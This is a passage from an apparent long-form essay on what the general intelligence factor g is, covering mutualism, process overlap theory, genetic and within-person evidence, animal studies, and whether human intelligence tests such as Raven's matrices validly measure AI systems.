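In both theories so far, the correlations come from what people use while taking the tests. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed instead that they arise during childhood, as abilities help one another develop. For example, a child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, and those strategies help the child use that memory better. They call this mutualism, a term from biology, and compare the mind to a lake. If some lakes have clearer water, more plants and more kinds of fish than others, biologists look at how the parts of the lake affect one another rather than assuming that the better lakes have more of a general lake factor.

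The growth of each ability follows this equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The term aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) describes how the ability would grow alone. The number aᵢ sets the pace, and Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help, which might depend on the size or speed of the brain systems behind it. While xᵢ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth speeds up as the ability improves. As xᵢ approaches Kᵢ, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

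The other term adds the help from every other ability. Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly ability j helps ability i, and it is multiplied by xⱼ, so a well-developed ability helps more. The strengths in M are the same for everyone. People differ only in their starting levels, growth rates and limits. In the main simulation these are all uncorrelated, so someone with a high limit for memory is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for reasoning.

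Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, an average limit of 3 and every M set to 0.05. The abilities then settle at about 12, since 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. If one person's limit for memory is 4 instead of 3, memory settles at 13.1, and each of the other fifteen abilities rises from 12 to about 12.2. Across people, the abilities correlate at about 0.5 on average, even though their limits are unrelated, and a one-factor model fits the scores well. When the researchers set every M to zero, the correlations vanished. When they kept M at zero but made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a single underlying capacity would, the results were almost the same as with mutualism.

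The model can also produce the hierarchy found in real test batteries. When the abilities are split into four groups, with M set to 0.08 within each group and 0.02 between groups, the scores fit four broad factors with a general factor above them. The model also allows some abilities to hinder others, as long as the effects are positive on average.

Jensen and Eysenck's objections to sampling don't apply to mutualism. Two abilities can correlate in adults because one helped the other develop years earlier, even if they no longer share any process. Mutualism also changes what a high g loading means. In the model, an ability can have a high loading because it strongly helps all the others or merely because it receives a lot of help from them, and researchers can't tell which from the loading alone.

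### A bottleneck in attention

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they explain correlations between tests by the processes the tests share, but they specify which ones. Some are specific to verbal, spatial or fluid reasoning problems. Others are executive processes, which control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Many kinds of problem require some executive processes, but none of these processes is required for every problem.

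Another difference from Thomson is that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. In a simple version of the theory's formula, the chance of solving a spatial problem is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θg − bg)) × 1/(1 + e^−(θs − bs))

where θg is the person's strength in the executive processes that the problem needs, θs is their strength in the spatial ones, and bg and bs are the problem's difficulty in each respect. Someone who is average in both and faces an average problem has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With spatial skill two standard deviations above average, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.88, or 44%. It can never exceed 50%, however good the spatial skill, because the executive half of the problem still defeats the person half the time. Weak control of attention therefore lowers scores on every kind of test.

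Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive. Each fluid reasoning problem used about 14 executive processes and 6 specific ones, while each verbal or spatial problem used about 6 executive and 14 specific. The scores fitted the standard hierarchy well, with g at the top and fluid reasoning closest to it, even though the simulation included no general ability. *What Is IQ?* describes IQ in this theory as an "emergent formative construct", meaning that it results from people's specific abilities rather than causing them.

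Real data have supported the theory less well. It predicts that several separate attention processes each explain some of g that the others don't. Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies, with 243, 234 and 945 people, and found that only one measure of executive function did so. They attributed this largely to problems in how those studies measured attention, which is plausible, since laboratory attention tasks often measure individual differences poorly. Another reanalysis, *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021), found that what different executive tasks had in common reflected general processing speed, and that this correlated moderately with fluid intelligence. That finding is at least as easy to explain with a single capacity as with many separate ones.

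### What the genes show

Researchers can't decide between these theories using only correlations from one group of adults, so they need other evidence. The largest body of it is genetic. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, used seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The number of people who had taken each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679. The researchers estimated how far the genetic variants associated with better scores on one test are also associated with better scores on another, across the whole genome.

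They found that all the genetic correlations were positive, with an average of 0.53. The scores themselves correlated at only 0.23, partly because several of the tests were short and so had more random error, which weakens ordinary correlations but not genetic ones. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance across the tests. It accounted for 95% in a task of switching between numbers and letters in order, but only 9% in reaction time, which counts against the view that g is mainly speed of response. In a separate Scottish sample of 6,950 people who took four other tests, the average genetic correlation was 0.52.

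Every one of the theories can accommodate genetic g, so finding it does not establish the single cause that Spearman was looking for. If there is one capacity, genes affect the tests through it. If Thomson was right, a gene that affects one small process affects every test that uses the process, and the genetic correlations follow the same √(pᵢpⱼ) rule as the other correlations. In process overlap theory, genes for executive processes likewise affect every test that uses those processes. Under mutualism, a gene that raises the limit of one ability indirectly raises all the other abilities. De la Fuente and colleagues say that their results are not enough to determine what causes the positive manifold.

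Their results for individual regions of the genome are more informative. A variant that works through one general capacity should affect each test in proportion to that test's loading. In the mutualism simulation, a variant that raises only one ability's limit would affect that ability six times as much as any other. The researchers found 30 regions associated with genetic g, and only 3 of them departed significantly from the proportional pattern. This is some evidence that many genes have broad effects, but it is not strong. Single variants have such small effects that departures are hard to detect, and another 21 regions departed from the pattern without being linked to genetic g. A gene that improves neurons throughout the brain would also have general effects even if no general mental ability existed, because it would improve many separate processes at once.

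Jensen found that tests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable, which is a problem for mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. This brings back a little of the common cause that their model was meant to do without.

### Watching abilities develop

Mutualism is mainly a theory about development, so studies that follow people over time should be the best test of it. Nancy Bayley (1949) found essentially no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18, though scores from later in childhood correlated highly with those at 18. The mutualism model predicts this pattern, because starting levels and growth rates don't affect where abilities finally settle. But van der Maas and colleagues found the same rise in correlation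 when they simulated a single capacity, so Bayley's result fits both theories. A strong general factor in infants would be a serious problem for mutualism, but the limited evidence suggests that infants' scores on different tests correlate much less than older children's.

Rogier Kievit and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017). They tested older adolescents and young adults twice on vocabulary and matrix problems. People who began with larger vocabularies improved more at matrices (a standardised effect of 0.20), and people who began better at matrices gained more vocabulary (0.14). A model with these mutual effects fitted the data better than the other models they tried. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same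 in 227 children aged 6 to 8, tested three times. They also simulated data of the same kind and size and found that if one of the other models had been true, it would almost certainly have fitted best.

These results are the strongest evidence for mutualism. The effects are small, explaining 4% and 2% of the differences in improvement, although they could build up over a whole childhood. The studies are also observational. Children with large vocabularies may attend better schools or have more help at home, and either could improve their reasoning even if vocabulary has no effect. An experiment that taught vocabulary to some children and then measured their gains in reasoning would be more convincing.

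Schooling shows why the choice of theory matters in practice. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, statistical models have failed to confirm that education directly affects g. If g is a capacity that causes differences in specific abilities, this finding is rather discouraging, because it means education doesn't improve that capacity. If g only summarises how specific abilities correlate, there is no such capacity for education to affect, and schools could only teach specific skills.

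*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, a later comparison of these theories by van der Maas and others, allows that a general capacity, overlapping processes and mutualism may all play a role. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. Genes appear to have some broad effects, tests certainly overlap in what they require, and vocabulary and reasoning probably help each other a little. Nobody yet knows how much of the positive manifold each explains.

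### Which mechanism would an AI have to share?

Some prominent specialists now treat g as a result rather than a cause. Kevin McGrew, lead author of the Woodcock-Johnson battery and an expert on the CHC model, suggested in a podcast interview (announced in McGrew, 2026, in *Beyond IQ*) that g may be an emergent property, like the horsepower of an engine. Horsepower is real, and people can measure it and use it to predict how fast a car will accelerate, but it is not a part of the engine. An electric motor and a petrol engine can have the same horsepower without sharing any parts.

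People often ask whether an AI system has "the same mechanism" that makes humans generally intelligent. If human g is one capacity, the question is clear, though hard to answer until somebody identifies that capacity. Otherwise, the question doesn't refer to any one thing. On Thomson's theory, it would be about thousands of small processes, and an AI system might have some of them and lack others. On process overlap theory, it would be about a few dozen ways of controlling attention. Under mutualism, it would partly be about a person's history, because their abilities go together as a result of having developed together. An AI system could match all of an adult's abilities without anything like that history.

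Researchers can make progress by asking about particular processes instead, such as whether a model solving a matrix problem works out one rule, keeps it in some form of memory and then looks for the next, as people are thought to do. If it does, that is a reason to expect it to succeed on other tasks that need the same steps. Sceptics who say that AI systems lack the mechanism of general intelligence also have to specify which mechanism they mean, and psychologists have not yet agreed on one that people have.

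## Does a factor found across people describe any one mind?

The theories in the last section all explain why some people score higher than others. They start from correlations that exist only across a group of people. It is therefore worth asking whether g describes anything in a single person's mind before asking whether an AI system has whatever lies behind g.

### A variable that ranges over people

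In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test. He reads the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. A description of what he did would include perception, working memory and long-term memory, but not intelligence as a further step. Intelligence would come up only in explaining why Einstein got the answer and somebody else didn't.

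The factor model does not specify what happens inside each person. Suppose that 70% of people with John's level of g get a certain problem right. Each person at that level might have a 70% chance of solving it, or 70% of them might always solve it and the rest never. Scores from one sitting would look the same in both cases. Applying the group's model to John requires assuming that it also holds within each person. The factor model does not imply this assumption, which psychologists call local homogeneity. To check it directly, a researcher would have to give John the same problem many times and wipe his memory of it after each attempt.

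Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, apply the point to a theory that g evolved as a mechanism for solving new problems, such as stopping a bush fire. They reply that people don't have a g the way they have a heart; a person only has a position on g, as a runner has a position in a race. They compare g to birth weight, which affects people's later health and athletic ability. Researchers who couldn't weigh babies might still infer birth weight from the correlations among its effects. Birth weight would be a real common cause, but not a mechanism at work in anybody.

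Borsboom and his colleagues conclude that differences in g may cause differences in scores between people, but that a model of such differences doesn't support the claim that Einstein's g caused his answer. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it acts within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), where he credits the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. Weinberger seems to have a point, since two people can hardly get different scores unless something in them differs, but it needn't be the same thing in every pair of people. John may fail a matrix problem because he loses track of the patterns, while his equally intelligent nephew fails it because he can't rotate shapes in his head.

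### Capacities that factor analysis cannot see

Test designers leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, but even a capacity that every test requires may contribute nothing to g. Suppose every test requires people to keep the instructions in mind, and that doing so adds 50 points to everyone's score on each test. The rest of each score comes from a skill that only that test requires. These skills are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Because everyone has the shared capacity to the same degree, it raises the average on every test but leaves the correlations between tests at zero. Factor analysis would find no common factor, even though anyone who lost the capacity would lose 50 points on every test.

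If people differ in the capacity with a standard deviation of s points, the correlation between any two tests becomes s² ÷ (s² + 100).

| Standard deviation of the capacity | Average points it adds to each test | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.80 |

The tests depend on the capacity equally in every row, and only the differences between people change. Even a few unusual people can greatly affect the correlation. If 99 people in 100 have the full 50 points and one has none, the tests correlate at 0.20, although the other 99 minds are unchanged.

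Language is probably a real example of this. Borsboom and Dolan contrast it with g because nearly every child learns to speak, and anyone can watch a single child do so. People differ in how well they use language, and test scores reflect those differences, but the capacity to have a language at all hardly varies.

One AI system's scores on four tests can't show whether the tests correlate. With only one score per test there is no variation, so the formula for a correlation divides zero by zero. Jensen made the same point about people, writing that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1", meaning by studying one person.

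A researcher can still put the model's scores into the formula that estimates g for people, but the result may be meaningless. For example, arithmetic loaded at 0.68 on the general factor in the Scottish sample. If a pocket calculator scores three standard deviations above the human average in arithmetic, its estimated g is 0.68 × 3 = 2.04 standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people.

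### When the two structures match

The psychologist Peter Molenaar worked out when results about a group also hold for its members. He borrowed the idea of ergodicity from thermodynamics, as MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology* explains. A process is ergodic if following one member for a long time gives the same statistics as observing all the members at once. For test scores, this requires two conditions:

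- **Homogeneity:** the correlations between a person's scores over time are the same for everyone.
- **Stationarity:** the averages, variances and correlations do not change over time.

Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions. Learning alone violates the second condition, because people's averages rise with practice.

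Two test scores can rise together across people even when they move in opposite directions within each person. Suppose Ann averages 10 points on both a memory test and a reasoning test, Ben averages 20 on both, and Cara averages 30. Each has a fixed amount of effort to divide between the tests, so every day they score 2 points above their average on one and 2 points below it on the other. Within each person, the two scores correlate at −1. Now suppose a researcher tests all three on a day when Ann and Cara favour memory and Ben favours reasoning. Their memory and reasoning scores are 12 and 8 for Ann, 18 and 22 for Ben, and 32 and 28 for Cara. Across the three people, these scores correlate at 0.90, even though each person does worse on one test on the days they do better on the other.

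Even if a factor model fits scores across people very well, those people may not share a factor structure. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had a different structure, so one person's scores over time followed one factor, another's followed two, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's scores from a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted excellently.

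### A hundred days of testing

Psychologists have seldom tested the same people often enough to compare the two structures in real data. The main exception is the COGITO study in Berlin, which Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. Over about six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 each did nine tasks on about 100 days. Three tasks measured perceptual speed (for instance, deciding whether two strings of digits were identical), three measured memory for lists, pairs or positions, and three measured working memory. The researchers adjusted how long items stayed on screen for each person so that the memory tasks were neither too easy nor too hard.

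This gave each participant their own table of correlations, showing which of their scores rose and fell together from day to day. The researchers compared these tables with the usual kind, which they calculated across people from tests taken before the daily sessions. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two tables are identical and grows with the information lost by using one in place of the other. The average divergence was 5.90, while chance alone would have produced about 0.85. For comparison, treating the three broad abilities as unrelated would give a divergence from the usual table of only 0.80, and treating them as one ability would give 11.36. The participants' tables also differed greatly from one another, with an average divergence of 6.84.

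Some of the day-to-day correlation came from practice, which slowly improved many scores at once. After the researchers removed these trends, no participant's table overlapped with the tables across people. They then tried to predict each person's score on one task from their other eight scores that day. For almost every task, predictions based on the correlations across people were no better than guessing the person's average.

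The general factor didn't vanish completely, but it was much weaker within people once the trends were removed. In the average of all the participants' tables, working memory loaded on it at 1.00, as it did across people, but perceptual speed loaded at −0.06, compared with 0.27 across people.

These results are strong evidence against reading the human hierarchy of abilities as a diagram of one mind, but weaker evidence against a general capacity. If people have such a capacity and it stays constant for six months, it can't cause their scores to vary from day to day, just as a capacity everyone has equally can't cause differences between people. Height helps explain why some people are better at basketball than others, but not why a player does worse on some days. Borsboom and colleagues call such a stable trait "locally irrelevant", since it distinguishes people without explaining any change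 within them. Daily scores also reflect mood, effort and changes of strategy, which Schmiedek and colleagues could not measure for each task.

Practice may also have changed what the tasks measured. Before the hundred sessions, the working memory factor's correlations with reasoning on a separate paper test were 0.82 to 0.96, depending on how fast the items appeared. Afterwards, they were 0.50 to 0.68. People had presumably found ways of doing these tasks that relied less on whatever the tasks share with reasoning.

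Correlations across people help predict how one person compares with others, so the woman who got 34 out of 36 on the matrix test still probably has a large vocabulary. But they give no reason to expect her vocabulary to be better than usual on a morning when she does unusually well on matrices. They also don't guarantee that practice on one task will improve another. So a company that trains an AI model on matrix problems can't rely on human correlations to predict which of the model's other abilities will improve.

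### Measuring the generality of one system

Even if a single system can't have a general factor, it can still do many kinds of task, and researchers can try to measure that breadth directly. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a way to do this in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Their measure can be calculated for a single person, animal or machine. They call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty. An agent that solves some very hard tasks but fails trivial ones has low generality, even if its total score is high.

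Calling an agent general because its scores are even is simpler, but it can mislead. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first gets some points on every task, while the second fails two completely, so the first looks more general. But sorting the problems another way shows that the first agent fails every problem of one kind, including the easy ones, while the second solves easy problems of all kinds and fails mainly the hard ones.

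Their measure starts from a difficulty h for each task. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks at difficulty h that the agent solves, its capability Ψ is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh

A second quantity, M = ∫hψ(h) dh, gives more weight to successes at higher difficulties. The spread S and the generality Γ are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing harder has M = Ψ²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Replacing any success on an easier task with a success on a harder one increases the spread.

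Suppose two agents attempt 40 problems, ten at each of four difficulty levels. Half the problems at each level are numerical and half are verbal. One of the agents, agent B, solves every numerical problem and no verbal ones.

| | Difficulty 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Total | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

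For agent A, using the midpoint of each band, M is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 2.2, and the spread is √(4.4 − 4) = 0.63. For agent B, M is 4 and the spread is √(8 − 4) = 2. The two agents have the same total and capability, but A is about three times as general.

Individuals can be general even when their population has no strong general factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people and found that no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Yet some people solved nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty and few beyond it. Conversely, a population with a strong general factor may include a few extreme specialists. Adding many copies of one specialised program to a population could drastically change its general factor without changing anyone's generality, provided each task's difficulty is determined from the task itself.

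The researchers also compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, in which the solver continues a sequence of letters. Two programs that looked only for arithmetic patterns scored very well, but they were less general than most of the people because they failed easy series of other kinds. On another set of problems, however, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

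The measure has two weaknesses. It covers only the tasks in the battery, so a high score for letter series is not evidence of generality beyond letter series. It also depends heavily on how researchers define difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer, while recognising a face is the other way round. If researchers base the scale of difficulty on people, a machine may look like a specialist partly because different tasks are hard for it.

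### General factors in other animals

Psychologists looked for g in other species long before anyone gave intelligence tests to language models. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) distinguishes a factor within a species, written g, from a factor between species, written G. In a species such as mice, g exists if individuals that do well on one task tend to do well on others. G exists if the same is true when whole species are compared.

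A general factor can exist within each species (g) without existing across species (G). In a family of bird species, for example, some might store food and have evolved an excellent memory for places but no other advantage. Within each species, healthier birds might do better on every task, which would produce g. Across the species, memory for places would be unrelated to other abilities, so there would be no G. Comparing people with an AI model is like comparing species, because they are different sorts of systems, so g among people can't settle the comparison.

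Evidence that a general factor explains differences between species is mixed. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) describes a study in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed on particular kinds of task, not in a general factor. The same tests can also produce different factors in different species. When researchers gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, six social tasks formed a separate factor in the children, but in the chimpanzees some social tasks grouped with physical ones.

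The best evidence for g within a species comes from mice. According to Burkart and colleagues, g generally explains 30 to 40% of the variation in their performance on tasks such as finding a route, telling smells apart and learning to avoid danger. Most of these studies used principal components, which give higher percentages than factors do, so the result is not as close to the human figure as it sounds. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that such methods can mislead when misapplied. If five tasks all correlate at 0.18, the average in their meta-analysis, the first component still captures (1 + 4 × 0.18) ÷ 5, or 34% of the variance. At the human average of about 0.45, it would capture 56%.

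Small samples can also make unrelated tasks appear to share a factor. In one study, researchers gave six tasks to 16 New Zealand robins and reported that the first component accounted for 34% of the variance. Six unrelated tasks would give about a third on average in a sample that small, so the percentage by itself is no evidence of g.

Burkart and colleagues therefore don't accept a factor as general intelligence until researchers have validated it. By general intelligence they mean reasoning and flexible behaviour, so the factor should predict these in tasks outside the original battery. Researchers also have to rule out other explanations. For example, timid mice might do badly in every maze because they are afraid to explore, which would produce a general factor that reflects timidity rather than intelligence.

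Mouse studies have met several of these requirements. Mice with a higher g searched a complex maze more efficiently and were better at inferring the meaning of a new item by ruling out familiar ones. Their g was related to selective attention and working memory, and training their working memory raised their g. Fear, anxiety and physical ability did not explain g, although some studies found that it correlated with a tendency to explore.

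Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, and that researchers can't use it to draw conclusions about how cognitive processes work or evolved. This is a fair criticism of studies that only identify a factor, but it applies less to the mouse experiments, which test predictions that could have failed. Even a validated factor may have different causes in different species, though. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) mentions the possibility that other animals rely more on learned associations in such tests, while people are more likely to look for rules. Burkart and colleagues say that researchers have hardly begun this kind of validation in primates, so it is not yet clear whether the general factor reported in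 chimpanzees measures reasoning.

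## Is a human test still valid when an AI takes it?

Researchers who study mice accept a factor as general intelligence only if it predicts what the animals do outside the original tests. Psychologists hold human tests to much the same standard. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the attribute its makers say it does. Showing this takes years of research on the kind of people who will take the test, and none of that research for the standard intelligence tests involved AI systems.

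### What stands behind a human score

The best-known matrix test is Raven's Progressive Matrices. John Raven, who had studied with Spearman, designed it in the 1930s for research on the causes of intellectual disability. He needed to test whole families, including people who couldn't read, at home, at school and in noisy workplaces, so he used shapes instead of words. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) explains that he ordered the problems by difficulty so that they would work like the marks on a ruler. Someone who fails one problem is unlikely to solve the harder ones after it.

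Nobody could tell from the problems alone that they measured intelligence, so psychologists had to compare people's scores with other evidence, mainly scores on other mental tests. Raven's correlated so highly with those tests that it sits at the centre of a well-known 1984 map of intelligence tests.

A raw score also means little until someone compares it with other people's. The Coloured version of Raven's, which psychologists often use with children under 11, and the main part of the Advanced version both have 36 problems. Most healthy adults would get 34 right on the Coloured version, but very few would on the Advanced one.

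To interpret raw scores, psychologists give the test to a large sample from a defined population, such as British adults of a certain age, and record how many people reach each score. These figures are the test's norms. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the norm group's average, and only about 2% of people score higher. Norms go out of date because raw scores change. They have risen substantially over the past century, so the same answers would earn a higher IQ on old norms than on new ones.

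An AI model that gets 34 on the Advanced version has outscored nearly everyone in the norm group, but everything else psychologists know about that score comes from studying people.

Much of that knowledge concerns life outside the test. Krolo and Bates (2026), in *Bright People Know More About Wine*, gave 525 people a short intelligence test and a wine exam. Although no one would guess it from looking at the intelligence test, people who scored higher on it knew more about wine (a standardised effect of 0.31), even after the researchers allowed for whether their jobs involved wine.

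Psychologists' most quoted figure of this kind comes from a 1998 review, which put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51 after statistical corrections. That now looks much too high. A 2026 synthesis in the *Journal of Business and Psychology* combined recent data on more than 109,000 workers from over 200 samples. *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the synthesis found a link less than half as strong as the 1998 figure.

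Another meta-analysis of studies from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, covered 40,740 people in 153 samples. The average correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for errors in the ratings of workers' performance and for the fact that employers have ratings only for the people they hired, who differ less from one another than applicants do. At a correlation of 0.22, someone who outscores 98 in 100 people on the test can expect to do better at work than about 67 in 100, instead of the 85 that the old figure implied.

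*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* replies that the result depends on how researchers measure performance. In a large US Army study, general mental ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 with proficiency in general soldiering. This is a good reply, although proficiency measures may favour people who are good at tests.

The dispute shows that even for people, researchers have to measure separately how well a score predicts each outcome. To learn what matrix scores predict about AI models, they would have to test many models and compare the scores with how well those models do on other tasks.

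### Do the conditions for validity carry over?

Yang and Kunda ask whether AI testing has two of the things that make human intelligence tests valid. One is the link between the scores and what "intelligence" refers to. Psychologists first noticed that people's scores on many tasks correlate, and then used the word for whatever causes the correlations. If an AI system gets similar scores, the cause may be something else. Yang and Kunda conclude that researchers must show that the same or equivalent mechanisms produce the performance, and that until they do, they should describe an AI system's abilities separately from human ones.

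It is reasonable to worry that an AI system may not solve a test the way people do, but requiring evidence that it does sets a stricter standard than psychologists meet for people. They were using Raven's matrices decades before anyone had a detailed account of how people solve them, and they still disagree about what causes g. But they had evidence that people's scores predicted other things. A shared mechanism would be a good reason to expect an AI system's scores to predict the same things, but direct evidence that they do would work just as well. Without either kind of evidence, we can't tell what else a system can do from its score.

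Yang and Kunda's other condition concerns test design. Intelligence tests for people are short enough not to exhaust them. The problems vary, the drawings contain nothing irrelevant, and the difficulty rises evenly from very easy to very hard. Datasets made for training and testing AI systems seldom have these features. One such dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices, contains 1.2 million puzzles that a program built from 29 combinations of rules, objects and attributes. When researchers gave people 18 of these puzzles, participants who were new to them failed almost all, while experienced participants scored above 80%. Scores on an intelligence test shouldn't depend so heavily on practice, so the dataset would be a poor measure of fluid reasoning even in people.

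This criticism doesn't apply when a general-purpose model takes the published Raven's test, which has all its original features. But the designers chose those features with people in mind. Simple drawings keep irrelevant influences from affecting human test takers, and a machine may respond to something the designers didn't think of.

### Solving the puzzle without looking at it

This happened with RAVEN, a dataset of matrix puzzles for AI systems that takes its name from the human test. Each puzzle has eight answer options. The program that generated them made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one, so that a solver would have to work out every rule to be sure of the answer. Unfortunately, the method also gives the answer away. Here is a smaller example with four options:

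| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Triangle | Large | Grey |
| B | Square | Large | Grey |
| C | Triangle | Small | Grey |
| D | Triangle | Large | Black |

Three of the four options are triangles, three are large and three are grey. Only option A has all three attributes, so the program must have made the others from it, and anyone can work this out without seeing the puzzle.

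Two research groups separately found in 2021 that models could often choose the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the puzzle. According to Yang and Kunda, these models were correct from just over 70% to more than 90% of the time, when guessing would give 12.5%. Some scored higher this way than when they were also shown the puzzle.

One group repaired the dataset by choosing three attributes, allowing two values for each, and using all eight combinations as the options. Every value then appears in exactly four options, so counting no longer helps. The other group made each new option by changing an attribute of one picked at random from those already made. Models that saw only the options scored below 20% on these repaired versions.

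A person could use the same shortcut, but is unlikely to notice it while solving a few dozen unfamiliar puzzles. Training a model on thousands of puzzles with the right answers marked strengthens any pattern that leads to those answers, even one that involves no reasoning. Studies of people therefore can't show that a test has no shortcuts a machine could use.

These experiments don't show that today's leading models rely on such shortcuts. The models tested had trained on RAVEN itself, and a shortcut that relies on its answer options can't work on a test that has none.

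### Practice before the test

Practice can also raise a score without raising the ability the test is supposed to measure, so psychologists keep the problems in intelligence tests secret. But AI systems have often trained on problems very similar to the ones in the test.

In February 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, responded by challenging Watson, or any other computer, to take a new battery of tests that he and other intelligence researchers would put together. At the easier level, the programmers would know in advance what kinds of problem to expect, but at the harder level they wouldn't. Only a computer that passed at the harder level would count as truly intelligent. If programmers know the kind of problem, they can find a method themselves and write it into the program,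 and the computer's score then mostly reflects their intelligence.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) extends this point to systems that learn. He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a task by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good move for each, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it would play extremely well, but it would be no better at learning anything else.

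OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this in practice. After training on 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players, though only in a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found within days strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet argues that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong player must have learned it with a general ability to learn, which would have worked for many other skills too. Krolo and Bates's wine study fits this reasoning, since its more intelligent participants had learned more about wine, which few of them needed to know for work. What a person has learned is thus a sign of how well they learn. The same inference from an AI's test scores fails when a developer can supply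 almost unlimited training. It seems natural partly because we are used to making it about people.

Gignac and Szodorai reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing intelligence tests from achievement tests. They argue that current ways of training and testing AI produce evidence of artificial achievement or expertise rather than artificial intelligence.

People also learn before they are tested. By the age of thirty, the woman who scored 34 out of 36 has spent many years at school and has probably seen similar puzzles in magazines. Chollet accepts that people and animals rely heavily on both inborn knowledge and experience. So prior learning alone can't disqualify an AI system.

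Test norms assume that a test-taker has prepared about as much as the norm group did. If everyone in that group has practised about the same amount, the practice raises all their scores without changing their ranking. But suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a man of average ability gains 8 points by practising for a hundred hours. His score is now 1.6 standard deviations above average, which makes him appear more able than about 95 in 100 people. A psychologist who knew about the practice would refuse to interpret his score. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, perhaps including similar puzzles with their solutions, so its score warrants at least as much caution.

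For many purposes, how a model prepared for a test doesn't matter. Someone who wants a contract checked cares whether the model checks it well, not how it learned to, and Chollet agrees that measuring skill is right when skill is all one wants. Preparation matters when the score is used as evidence about tasks unlike any in the training.

### GPT-6 Astra and unfamiliar games

Chollet's remedy was to test systems on tasks that their developers couldn't prepare for, and to account for how much knowledge and experience each system brings. The benchmark he proposed grew into the ARC-AGI series. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. Each action gives the player experience with the game, so scoring that rewards using few actions comes close to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it.

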